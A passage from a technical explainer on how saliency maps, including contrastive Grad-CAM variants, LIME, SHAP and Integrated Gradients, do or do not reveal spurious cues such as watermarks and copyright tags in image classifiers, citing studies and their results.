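$$z_1 = 5o + w, \qquad z_2 = 5o - w, \qquad z_3 = 0$$

The shape separates the dogs from the cats, but only the watermark separates the two breeds. For a picture with $o = w = 1$, the logits are 6, 4 and 0, and the probabilities are 87.9%, 11.9% and 0.2%. If we remove the watermark, each breed has a probability of 49.8%.

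The importance of each cue depends on the output we explain:

| Explained output | Method | Dog's shape | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | gradient | 5 | 1 |
| $z_1 - z_3$ | gradient | 5 | 1 |
| $z_1 - z_2$ | gradient | 0 | 2 |
| $\log p_1$ | gradient | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| $\log p_1$ | Integrated Gradients from $o = w = 0$ | 0.39 | 0.58 |

The map for $z_1$ weights the shape five times as much as the watermark. This fairly explains why the network predicted breed 1 rather than "cat", but is misleading about why the network predicted breed 1 rather than breed 2. An engineer who sees the dog highlighted might wrongly conclude that the network has learned to recognise the breed.

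The gradient of the log-probability gives a very different picture. It equals

$$\nabla \log p_1 = \nabla z_1 - \sum_k p_k \nabla z_k$$

so the shape's score is $5p_3$, or about 0.01, and the watermark's is $1 - p_1 + p_2$, or about 0.24. The network has already almost ruled out "cat", so a slightly clearer shape would hardly change the probability. Integrated Gradients gives the shape more credit because its path starts from a blank picture, for which all three classes are equally likely. The choice of output therefore matters as well as the number of classes, and so does the comparison built into the method.

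Without the cats, the task has only two classes. A network with a single score would then use $z_1 - z_2 = 2w$, and any of the four methods would show only the watermark. But a network with two separate logits could still have $z_1 = 5o + w$ and $z_2 = 5o - w$. The shape would then dominate the map for $z_1$ without affecting the network's answers, as it does in the function $g$ above. So even with two classes, a map of one logit may not show the cue.

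### Why two logits often behave like one score

Ordinary training makes this kind of hiding less likely with two classes. For each example, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to logit $z_k$ is $p_k - 1$ for the correct class and $p_k$ for every other class. These gradients sum to zero across classes, so the changes that each gradient descent step makes to the classes' last-layer weights also sum to zero.

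In a two-class network, each training step subtracts from one class's weights whatever it adds to the other's. If both sets of weights start near zero, the two logits end up nearly opposite. In the example, they would be $w$ and $-w$, and a map of either would show the watermark.

With more classes, only the sum over all of them stays fixed. Suppose the two breeds compete with $K - 2$ other classes, all with a logit of zero. The mean logit is then $10o/K$. Subtracting it from every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged and makes the logits add up to zero, which gives

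$$z_1 = 5\left(1 - \frac{2}{K}\right)o + w$$

The shape's weight in this logit is zero with two classes, 1.67 with three, 4 with ten and 4.99 with 1,000. The watermark's weight is always 1. Adding classes that the shape helps to rule out makes the shape more prominent in the map, although the shape still doesn't help separate the two breeds.

This calculation describes an idealised last layer trained by plain gradient descent. Starting the weights far from zero or adding another training objective can break the symmetry between two logits.

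### Comparing the true class with the false class

A contrastive map explains the difference between class scores instead of a single score. With two classes, this means subtracting one class's map from the other's. In *Divisive Decisions*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) did this with class activation maps, a predecessor of Grad-CAM. They subtracted the incorrect class's map from the correct class's map before rescaling. Rescaling each map separately first would have lost the relative size of their values.

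To test whether the difference map shows evidence that a single map misses, they trained two-class networks with an additional objective that pushed the map for the correct class towards the edges of the picture. In several examples, that map showed mostly edges, while the difference map showed the chest in an X-ray or the area around the eyes in a face. This demonstrates that a single map can miss the evidence a two-logit network uses, at least when the network is trained to make that happen. However, the comparison uses only a few illustrative pictures, and nobody measured how often the difference map was right.

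Piland and colleagues also trained networks to make their difference maps match regions that people considered important. Compared with training on the correct-class map alone, this raised the AUC for detecting synthetic faces from 0.602 to 0.651. It slightly lowered the AUC for chest X-rays, from 0.866 to 0.857, and for detecting fake irises, from 0.786 to 0.770. They limited the study to two classes and expected difficulties with more, partly because it is unclear which false class to use for the comparison.

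### Which classes to subtract

For more than two classes, most contrastive methods subtract some weighted combination of the other logits:

$$z_t - \sum_{s \neq t}\alpha_s z_s$$

Mean contrast gives all the other classes equal weight. Max contrast uses only the strongest rival. Wang and Wang propose weighted contrast, which favours likelier rivals:

$$\alpha_s = \frac{e^{z_s}}{\sum_{k \neq t} e^{z_k}}$$

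In the three-class example, with $o = w = 1$, these choices give the following gradients for class 1:

| What we subtract from $z_1$ | Dog's shape | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 1 |
| Mean of the other logits | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Logit of the strongest rival | 0 | 2 |
| Weighted combination | 0.09 | 1.98 |

Mean contrast changes the map little when there are many classes. In *DiffGradCAM*, Piland and colleagues compared contrastive maps with ordinary Grad-CAM maps on 5,000 ImageNet pictures, with all maps rescaled from 0 to 1. Across the four networks they tested, the mean squared difference was always below 0.001 for mean contrast and ranged from 0.03 to 0.09 for max contrast. They count mean contrast's small difference as an advantage because they wanted a drop-in replacement for Grad-CAM that is harder to manipulate. But mean contrast adds almost nothing for anyone looking for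 the cue that separates two similar classes.

One possible explanation is that the last layer's logits add up to zero. The mean of the logits other than $z_t$ is then $-z_t/(K-1)$. Subtracting this mean from $z_t$ multiplies $z_t$ by $K/(K-1)$, which only rescales the map.

Max contrast has a different weakness. The maps for the two most likely classes are exact negatives of each other, and neither contains any information about the third. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated Wang and Wang's experiments in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* and confirmed both this weakness and the weak effect of mean contrast.

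For most gradient-based methods, including the input gradient and Grad-CAM, weighted contrast gives the same map as explaining the probability $p_t$ directly, apart from its scale. With these methods it therefore takes only one backward pass. Integrated Gradients is an exception, because the probabilities, and with them the weights $\alpha_s$, change along the path from the baseline to the image. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, shows how this works for Grad-CAM. If $E_k$ is the map for logit $k$ before the ReLU step, the map for the probability of class $c$ is

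$$p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k\,(E_c - E_k)$$

Each term compares class $c$ with one rival and is weighted by the rival's probability. In one of Cai's examples, the Grad-CAM map for the "tiger cat" logit also highlighted a boxer dog in the same picture, while the map for the probability did not.

### Tests of weighted contrast

Wang and Wang give an example in which a network misidentified a black-footed albatross as a northern fulmar, a similar seabird, with a probability of 73.1% for the fulmar and 22.1% for the albatross. Grad-CAM highlighted the bird for both species. Blurring the regions that Grad-CAM marked as evidence against the albatross should have raised the albatross's probability, but it fell below 5%. When they blurred the regions that the weighted contrastive map marked as evidence against the albatross, its probability rose to 83.5%.

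They ran a similar test on a dataset of 200 bird species, using pictures for which the second most likely species had a probability above 10%. They kept only the regions that a map scored as evidence for that second species and blurred the rest. The second species' average probability relative to the most likely one rose from 29.0% to 40.6% with ordinary Grad-CAM and to 77.6% with the weighted version. Eriksson and colleagues reproduced the test and found similar increases, from 28.8% to 46.1% with ordinary Grad-CAM and to 75.9% with the weighted version.

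The tests are somewhat biased towards weighted contrast, because they measure changes in probability, which is exactly what the weighted map explains. They are good evidence that maps of a single logit don't show what separates similar classes. They don't establish that a contrastive map will reveal every spurious cue, and such a map shows only where the evidence lies. Eriksson and colleagues noticed one picture in which the weighted map for the most likely species highlighted a few spots of background, which suggests that the network may have been using something other than the bird.

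### Logits, probabilities and very confident networks

A saliency map computed from a class's probability can fail when that probability is very close to one. In Cai's formula, every other class's probability is then close to zero, so the whole map shrinks towards zero. One network gave "axolotl" a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$, and the map for that probability failed to highlight the animal. Computing the weighted contrast from the logits should avoid this, since its weights add up to one however high the probability is.

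Cai proposes to explain $z_c + \log p_c$ instead. This keeps the map from vanishing but brings back the evidence that classes share. In the three-class example, its gradient is 5.01 for the shape and 1.24 for the watermark, so the shape dominates again. This may be reasonable for locating an animal, but it is a poor way to find out what separates two breeds.

Published advice conflicts on whether to use logits or probabilities. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) suggests logits for Grad-CAM, to avoid vanishing gradients, and probabilities for Integrated Gradients. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports better results with probabilities for Grad-CAM and logits for Integrated Gradients. Researchers often don't state which they used. Wang and Wang note that engineers usually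 build classifiers in PyTorch, a common programming library, without the final softmax step. Popular explanation tools therefore apply Integrated Gradients to a logit, even though its inventors meant it to explain the probability.

### The cost of comparing every pair

Weighted contrast combines all the rivals in one map. To see what separates each class from every other class, we would need a map for each pair. The map for $z_a - z_b$ is the negative of the map for $z_b - z_a$, so the number of different maps is

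$$\frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

With one map for each pair of classes, a picture has one map if there are two classes, 45 if there are ten and 499,500 if there are 1,000. The main obstacle is inspecting them, since nobody can look at half a million maps for each picture. Computing them is more manageable. For methods such as Grad-CAM, one can compute a map for each logit before the ReLU step and subtract one map from another, so 1,000 backward passes are enough for all 499,500 pairs.

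*CASE* (2025) compares a class only with the few classes that the network most often confuses it with. It averages the gradients of those classes and removes the part of the target class's gradient that points in the same direction as this average. In the three-class example, with breed 2 as the only comparison, the gradient for the shape falls from 5 to 0.38 and the gradient for the watermark rises from 1 to 1.92.

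Choosing which classes to compare by how often the network confuses them can miss spurious cues. If a watermark separates two breeds almost perfectly in the data used to count errors, the network will rarely confuse the breeds, so the method may leave out the comparison that would reveal the watermark.

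## Two-class tasks where saliency maps appear to expose the flaw

Two well-known classifiers, one that recognised wolves by the surrounding snow and one that recognised horses by a copyright tag, helped to establish saliency maps as a way of catching spurious cues. Each classifier made a yes-or-no decision from a single score, so a map of that score could not mix in evidence about other classes. The maps highlighted cues that the classifiers did use. But later experiments with controls have shown that several common methods highlight a watermark almost as strongly when it never predicted the class in training as when it did.

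### Wolves in the snow

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained the wolf classifier to be bad. They picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then trained a logistic regression, which computes a single score for "wolf" against "husky", on features from an early layer of a pretrained network. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

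They explained the classifier's answers with LIME, a method they introduced in the same paper. LIME hides different segments of a picture, records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. A segment's weight in that model is its importance.

The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct. In the other two, the classifier mistook a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf. Before seeing the explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterward, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

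The explanations clearly drew attention to the snow, although nearly half of the students had already suspected it from the classifier's two mistakes. But the students judged only a classifier that used snow, so we can't tell how many would have wrongly suspected the background if the classifier had used the animals.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained two text classifiers to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, one on the full posts and one on posts stripped of many features that do not generalise. The classifier trained on the full posts scored higher on newsgroup test data, 94.0% against 88.6%, but lower on web pages about the same subjects, 57.3% against 69.0%. Crowd workers who saw explanations of both classifiers side by side were good at choosing the one that would do better in practice. They had two classifiers to compare, though, and needed no expertise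 to see that an author's name has little to do with religion.

### Horses with a copyright tag

The cue in the horse example got into the data by accident. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019) examines a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. The cue is a source tag that appears in about a fifth of the benchmark's horse pictures. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the pictures came from an automatic crawl of the photo site Flickr, and the organisers and participants of the PASCAL VOC challenge overlooked the tags for many years.

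The benchmark has 20 classes, although later papers sometimes describe the task as telling horses from cars. The task is multi-label, so "horse" has its own yes-or-no score, and a saliency map of that score concerns only whether there is a horse. The example is therefore closer to a two-class task than to one in which 20 logits compete.

The classifier used Fisher vectors rather than a neural network. Fisher vectors are an older technique that summarises small patches of an image as statistics. Lapuschkin and colleagues computed the classifier's map with LRP and found most of the relevance in the lower left corner, on the tag. They also fine-tuned a neural network on the same data, and its map for the same kind of picture highlighted the horse and rider.

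They then edited the pictures. Cutting out the tag considerably lowered the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" score but barely changed the neural network's. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". These edits are much stronger evidence than the map, because they show that the answer changes with the tag.

Inspecting maps one by one is slow, so the researchers also grouped the maps of all the horse pictures by similarity. They found four patterns: the horse and rider, the tag in upright pictures, the tag in wide pictures, and hurdles or other surroundings of riding. So the tag was one of several cues, as expected if four-fifths of the horse pictures lack it.

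The same grouping exposed a flaw in the neural network. The researchers had padded the borders of pictures to make them square, and in aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue. The network had learned to treat this padding as a sign of aeroplanes, and its output changed a great deal when the researchers padded the pictures differently. They had already looked through maps for all 20 classes without noticing the flaw.

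### Marking all of the cats, or half of them

*Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency*, a 2022 interactive article from Google's People + AI Research group (PAIR), compares networks that tell cats from dogs. One was trained on pictures without watermarks, and another on a set in which every cat picture had a watermark in the corner. Both did well on 50 test pictures in which the cats were watermarked. But the network trained on watermarked cats classified almost all pictures without watermarks as dogs.

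The article measures how well a saliency map exposes the flaw by counting how many of the 0.5% of pixels with the largest squared gradients lie in a rectangle around the watermark. For the network trained on marked cats, most of these pixels were inside the rectangle. The maps were less clear for pictures without a watermark, and a few missed the corner entirely even though the network had misclassified the picture.

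The maps did worse when only half of the cats in the training set had watermarks. If there are as many dogs as cats and no dog is marked, every marked image shows a cat, but an unmarked image is only twice as likely to show a dog as a cat. The maps still highlighted the watermark on marked dogs that the network mistook for cats. The network also mistook many unmarked cats for dogs, and very few of the maps for those cats highlighted the empty corner.

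Some of those maps may be accurate even though they don't highlight the corner. Google PAIR points out that this network had learned about the animals as well as the watermark, and may have misjudged some unmarked cats because it was poorly trained, not because the watermark was missing.

Another network in the article relied on the animal's colour. Its saliency maps highlighted the face and body, the regions most viewers would want a network to use, so an engineer could have concluded from them that nothing was wrong.

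### Planted artefacts in pairs of bird species

Researchers can grade a saliency map only if they know which cue the network used, and they can't be sure of that just because they planted one. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) re-examined a dataset of dogs and birds whose makers had assumed that a network would rely entirely on the planted backgrounds. A network trained on it was accurate from the background alone and also from the animal alone.

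Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by removing any link between the bird and its label. They took pairs of similar species, such as two kinds of tern, and reassigned the two labels at random. Then they altered every picture with the positive label, using a watermark, blur, noise, or a change in brightness or hue. Only the alteration predicted the label, so a network with high accuracy had to be using it. Of 100 networks, 70 reached more than 95% accuracy.

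The researchers graded each map by the share of importance that fell in the altered region $F$:

$$A(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F}|s_i|}{\sum_{i}|s_i|}$$

where $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$. For a network that uses nothing else, this should be close to 100%. None of the five methods they tested achieved that consistently. The methods were the input gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP, which estimates how much each part of a picture contributes on average when various other parts are hidden. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% when the altered region covered 40% of the picture. Scores scattered at random would have put 40% there.

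The maps often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues think the network probably checks for a watermark and outputs the other class if it finds none, which leaves no particular place to highlight. SHAP also gave more credit to watermarks that were easier to see, although people most need a map to find the ones they would overlook.

In a further test, the birds kept some of their value. The researchers preserved each original label with probability $r$, so that a network using only the bird could be right at most a share $r$ of the time. The Shapley value, the rule from game theory that SHAP approximates, gives a cue credit for the accuracy it adds, averaged over the cases where the other cue is missing and where it is available. For a perfect network, the artefact's credit is at least

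$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - 0.5) + (1 - r)\big]$$

The gain over guessing is 0.5, so the artefact's share of the credit is at least $1.5 - r$. If $r$ is 0.8, the artefact should get at least 70%. SHAP gave watermarks less credit as $r$ rose, as it should. Zhou and colleagues found no such trend for the other artefacts, even with SHAP. They recommend testing a method on networks that are certain to use a known cue before relying on it for a real network.

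### The same watermark in three training sets

These tests measure whether a map finds a cue that the network uses. An engineer also needs to know whether a map will highlight a cue that the network has no reason to use, which Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested in *Feature salience*. They made three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat pictures and 4,800 dog pictures. In the first, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark near the top. In the second, half of each class had the watermark, and in the third, none did.

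They trained convolutional networks on each version and tested them on all three. The table gives the AUC for telling dogs from cats, averaged over 25 combinations of data split and starting weights.

| Watermarks in training | Tested with 80% of dogs and 20% of cats marked | Tested with half of each marked | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 92.3% | 79.0% | 86.3% |
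| Half of each | 88.7% | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| None | 84.7% | 87.1% | 89.8% |

The networks trained on the unbalanced watermark had learned to use it. Their AUC fell by 13 points when the watermark stopped predicting the class. Networks trained on the balanced version did equally well on all three test sets, so balancing this cue worked.

A useful map should therefore mark the watermark heavily for the unbalanced networks and much less for the balanced ones. Clark and colleagues measured this as the average importance of the watermark's pixels $W$ divided by the average over all $D$ pixels:

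$$RIW = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i \in W} |a_i|}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} |a_i|}$$

A value of 1 means that the watermark's pixels are no more important than the rest. They computed it for every test picture with and without the watermark, using Integrated Gradients, the related Gradient SHAP, two variants of LRP, and Deconvolution, an older method that passes signals backwards through the network to the pixels.

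The ratio was typically around 2 for all the networks on pictures with the watermark, and around 1 on the same pictures without it. The watermark covers about 12% of the picture, so a ratio of 2 means it receives roughly a quarter of the total importance. The next table shows how much of the variation in the ratio each factor explains.

| Method | Watermark in the picture, all networks | Watermark in the picture, unbalanced and balanced networks | Whether training was unbalanced or balanced |
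|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45% | 61% | 2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 64% | 70% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 68% | 2% |
| LRP-ε | 67% | 70% | 3% |
| LRP-αβ | 54% | 67% | 3% |

All five methods gave the watermark slightly more importance when it had predicted the class in training. The difference was statistically significant but far too small for an engineer to tell which kind of network had produced a given map. The ratio was highest for networks that had never seen a watermark. For comparison, the researchers applied a simple edge detector to the pictures, without any network, and it also highlighted the watermark.

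The maps also did not reflect the information in the watermark's absence. In the unbalanced training set, an empty space at the top of the picture indicated a cat as reliably as the watermark indicated a dog. Yet the ratio stayed near 1 on unmarked pictures, even for the networks that had learned the correlation.

### What happens when white becomes zero

Clark and colleagues suspected that the maps followed whatever stood out in a picture. To test this, they reversed the number code for colours, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black, and trained new networks. The pictures contained the same information, and the new networks performed much as before, with AUC again dropping after unbalanced training.

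Several of the maps reversed. With Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the pale watermark now lowered the importance of its area in all three settings. Integrated Gradients did the same for the unbalanced and balanced networks. So changing which colour counted as zero was enough to lower the watermark's importance in these maps, even for networks that relied on it. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark extra importance.

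The factor $x_i - x'_i$ in Integrated Gradients explains at least part of this. With a baseline of zero, the factor is large for a bright pixel under the usual code and small under the reversed code. The basic form of LRP has a similar factor in networks built from ReLU units.

A second study used brightness, which affects the whole picture. In a set of 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, Clark and colleagues darkened half of the animals and lightened half of the vehicles. Networks trained on these pictures had an AUC of 96.8% on similar data but only 64.3% when brightness was no longer correlated with class. Again, four of the five methods gave more importance to lightness in brighter pictures and less in darker ones, regardless of how the network had been trained. The exception, deconvolution, responded to the changes in brightness only for networks that had learned to use them,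 as a map should.

### How far the result goes

The study shows that these maps are a poor guide to whether a network learned a spurious correlation. They may still accurately describe the network's response to an individual picture, because a watermark can affect an output even if it predicted nothing in training. Clark and colleagues discuss suppressors, which are cues that don't predict the label but help a network interpret other cues. For example, a network trained on balanced watermarks may use the watermark's pixels to correct for how the watermark changes the appearance of the ear underneath.

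The networks that had never seen a watermark could not have learned such a correction. But their AUC dropped from 89.8% to 87.1% when half of the pictures had one, so the unfamiliar mark disturbed their outputs, and some of the importance their maps assigned to it may be accurate. The result with the reversed colour code is harder to justify, because the amount of importance assigned then depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

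The researchers also took the absolute value of every score before averaging. After unbalanced training, the watermark should push the output towards "dog" in most pictures. After balanced training, its effects should be smaller or point in different directions, and might partly cancel out. A signed total over the watermark could therefore distinguish the two kinds of network better than the absolute one, but the researchers did not test this.

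Half of the pictures in the analysis had no watermark, and all the networks gave nearly the same ratio on those, which lowers the percentage of variation explained by training. But even on watermarked pictures, the distributions for the unbalanced and balanced networks were hard to tell apart, except with LRP-αβ.

Clark and colleagues used one modest type of convolutional network and each method's default settings. They did not test the plain gradient, Grad-CAM, LIME or contrastive maps. That may be one reason Google PAIR, which used squared gradients and only the most extreme pixels, found a clearer difference between its networks. The difference was also easier to detect because every cat in one of its training sets had a watermark and no picture in the other did.

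Salience alone does not explain the horse example either. The tag was equally visible to both classifiers, but it dominated the map only for the classifier that used it. This is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, because the two classifiers were very different kinds of model and Lapuschkin and colleagues were describing selected pictures. It still suggests that what a model has learned can sometimes change the map a great deal.

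A highlighted cue is best treated as a hypothesis about what the network relies on. In the classic cases, the proof of reliance did not come from the saliency map. Lapuschkin and colleagues moved the tag, Ribeiro and colleagues had chosen the training pictures themselves, and Google PAIR had test pictures without watermarks. The map alone does not show that the network would answer differently without the cue.

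### Backgrounds that matter without being a flaw

Even a cue that affects the answer is not necessarily a sign of overfitting. In *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) examined the common assumption that a healthy classifier concentrates on the object and an unhealthy one on the background. Their task had 82 classes of German traffic sign rather than two, but they rendered the images by computer, so they could control the backgrounds exactly. In some training sets, each sign appeared in its most likely surroundings, with wildlife warnings in the countryside and warnings about children in town. In the others, the surroundings were random.

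The researchers used a version of SHAP to measure what share of the positive importance fell on the sign. For one network trained on head-on views, the share was 65.9% with random backgrounds and 63.3% with realistic ones. Informative backgrounds attracted a little more importance, as the usual assumption predicts. But about a third of the importance lay outside the sign even when the background had no connection with the class. The coarse grid of the maps does not explain this, because the share on the signs was even lower with a finer grid.

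The variety of signs had a larger effect than realistic backgrounds, which had lowered the share on the sign by at most 2.6 points. When the researchers trained networks on only round, only triangular or only rectangular signs, the share rose by 2.7 to 8.0 points. Sielemann and colleagues suggest that a network has to compare a sign with its background to detect the sign's outline, and that this matters less when all the outlines are the same. These networks also had only 25 classes to separate instead of 82, which may explain some of the increase.

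On test pictures with realistic backgrounds, networks trained on such backgrounds were consistently more accurate than the others, but often by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. Every network scored above 99%, so the task was too easy to show how much harm a background cue can do. The results do show that a network that works well can produce a saliency map with a good deal of importance outside the object.

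### Choosing between two train detectors

The students who studied the wolf classifier only had to notice a suspicious background. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, gave people with machine learning experience a more practical task. The researchers trained two networks to detect whether a photograph contained a train or a bus. One network's "train or bus" examples were really cars, vans and trucks. Participants studied 32 examples of the networks' answers, then judged which network was more likely to be right about new pictures.

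Some participants saw saliency maps only with the examples, and others also saw them with the questions. The researchers designed one artificial kind of map to give away the correct answer, as a rough upper limit on how much any map could help.

| Map | Accuracy with maps for the examples only | Accuracy with maps for examples and questions |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 68.6% | 66.7% |
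| Artificial | 72.2% | 75.6% |

Participants without maps scored 67.8%, and no group differed significantly from them after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, so people did not reliably benefit from a map that contained the answer. This is weak evidence that maps are useless, because the study divided only 43 people among seven groups, with margins of error around 10 points, and could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also tested wrong labels instead of a spurious cue.

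In their written comments, 41.7% of participants with the artificial map noted that one network responded to cars, compared with 16.7% of those without maps. On another task, the maps seem to have distracted participants, who had to predict whether blurring part of a picture would change a network's answer. Blurring made no difference if the network had detected no train or bus in the original. Among participants without maps, 83.3% described this simple pattern, compared with 12.5% of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps.

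## Multi-class tasks where saliency maps miss the flaw

Engineers often have a harder problem than the yes-or-no tasks with wolves and horses, because their network chooses among more than two classes and uses a cue that nobody has thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) deliberately set up this problem in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They concluded that saliency maps can confirm a visible cue the examiner already suspects, but do not reliably reveal one the examiner has no reason to suspect. Some of their measurements can be interpreted differently, and the number of classes may have little to do with the failures.

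### A hospital tag on one age group

They used hand X-rays in five age categories, knee X-rays in five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each collection they tied one class to an artificial cue, which was a small hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. On the hand X-rays, for example, they pasted the tag onto the pre-puberty images and no others.

To check that a network had learned the cue, they computed a spurious score. They took pictures without the cue that the network did not assign to the tied class $j$, added the cue, and recorded how often the answer changed to $j$:

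$$P\big(\hat{y}(x + \text{cue}) = j \;\big|\; \hat{y}(x) \neq j\big)$$

If the tag moves 900 of 1,000 such X-rays into the pre-puberty category, the score is 0.9. Unlike Yang and colleagues' measure of the same name, this one counts only changes in the network's answer. Adebayo and colleagues treated a network as flawed if its score was above 0.85 for one of the cues, and as sound if it was below 0.1 for every cue and every class. They left out networks in between, which use a cue only some of the time.

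They then computed maps with the input gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. Guided Backpropagation works like the input gradient but discards negative signals at every ReLU on the way back through the network. They compared maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They counted 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high.

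The test for a known cue compares a flawed network's map of a marked picture with an ideal map that highlights only the cue. The test for an unknown cue compares the flawed network's maps of unmarked pictures with a sound network's maps. If the two sets of maps look alike, an examiner who has only unmarked pictures will see nothing unusual. Two further measures deal with false alarms. One compares a sound network's map of a marked picture with the flawed network's map, and the other compares it with the ideal map.

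### A cue that the examiner suspects

The table gives the similarity between each network's maps of tagged pictures and a map that highlights only the tag.

| Pictures | Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Flawed | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands | Sound | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knees | Flawed | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
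| Knees | Sound | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dogs | Flawed | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs | Sound | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

For the flawed networks, the maps located the tag fairly well, especially on the hands and the dogs. But they also highlighted the tag for the sound networks, whose answers hardly ever changed when it was pasted in. On the hand X-rays, the flawed networks' maps scored 0.09 to 0.21 higher than the sound networks' maps. On the dog photographs, the difference almost disappeared, and with the plain gradient the sound networks' maps scored higher.

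So an engineer who suspects the tag and sees it highlighted has learned little about whether the network depends on it. Clark and colleagues found a similar result with watermarked images of cats and dogs, so this fault also occurs with two classes.

The maps did badly on blur even when the examiner knew to look for it. For the flawed networks, similarity to the ideal map was between 0.13 and 0.21 on the hand X-rays and never exceeded 0.35 on the other collections. However, an appendix table lists values from 0.49 to 0.92 for hand X-ray networks trained on blur. The paper does not define the measure used in that table, but its label suggests a comparison with the ideal map. The failure on blur is plausible because the cue is spread over the whole background, but the exact figures may be unreliable.

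Adebayo and colleagues also tested two explanation methods that don't produce saliency maps. One of them, TCAV, measures how strongly a class's score responds to a concept, which the user defines with example pictures. When the researchers supplied pictures with the tag or the stripes, TCAV detected the flawed networks' reliance on them and gave fewer false alarms than the maps. It did not detect blur. When they tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, TCAV's results for flawed and sound networks did not differ significantly.

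The other method ranks training pictures by their estimated influence on the network's error for a given test picture. When the test picture had the tag, more of the top-ranked training pictures also had it if the network was flawed than if it wasn't. The examiner therefore had to start from a tagged picture and notice what the top-ranked pictures had in common.

A method called ACE is meant to avoid this by cutting pictures into segments and treating the segments as candidate concepts. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the pictures that Adebayo and colleagues tried, and did not work for stripes or blur.

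### A cue that the examiner does not suspect

On unmarked pictures, three of the four methods gave similarities of 0.32 to 0.42 between the maps of networks that relied on the tag and those of sound networks. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that such maps would not warn an examiner. But on their own scale, almost all of these similarities are weak, and the two exceptions, 0.41 and 0.42 for dogs, are barely above the weak range. The similarities for networks that relied on blur were even lower, from 0.22 to 0.38. If that scale is taken literally, the maps of flawed and sound networks look quite different.

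The difference may not help anyone, though. Two sound networks with different starting weights might also produce only weakly similar maps, and none of the study's measures compares such a pair. Without this baseline, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the cue. A map can also change in a way that means nothing to a person. If the highlighted patch on a hand moves from one joint to another, the examiner has no reason to think of a tag that isn't in the picture. The similarity scores therefore don't establish the conclusion, though it may well be right.

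Guided Backpropagation is the exception, with similarities of 0.64 to 0.75 for the tag and 0.64 to 0.71 for blur. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier findings that methods of this kind barely depend on the weights in a network's later layers. Maps that depend so little on what the network learned will look alike whether or not the network is flawed. This may also be why the method produced so many false alarms.

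Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object to the similarity measure itself, which barely distinguished perfect maps from random noise in their tests. They built artificial maps for a network that had learned a stripe. On the known-cue test, perfect maps scored 1.000 and noise scored 0.965. On the unknown-cue test, where a lower score should mean a clearer warning, perfect maps scored 0.991 and noise scored 0.996.

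Adebayo and colleagues, however, report a similarity below 0.00023 for two random images. The formula for SSIM suggests how both results could be right. For two maps $a$ and $b$ it is

$$\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)}$$

where $\mu$ is a map's average, $\sigma^2$ its variance and $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero, and $c_2$ is usually 0.0009 for pixel values between 0 and 1. Take two unrelated maps with equal averages. If their standard deviation is 0.3, their similarity is about 0.005. If it is 0.001, the constant dominates and the similarity is 0.998. A difference in how the two teams scaled their maps could therefore explain the disagreement. The scores in the original study did vary widely, from 0.13 to 0.88, so the objection doesn't make them meaningless, but a fixed scale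 from weak to high similarity is hard to justify.

### Training a classifier to read the maps

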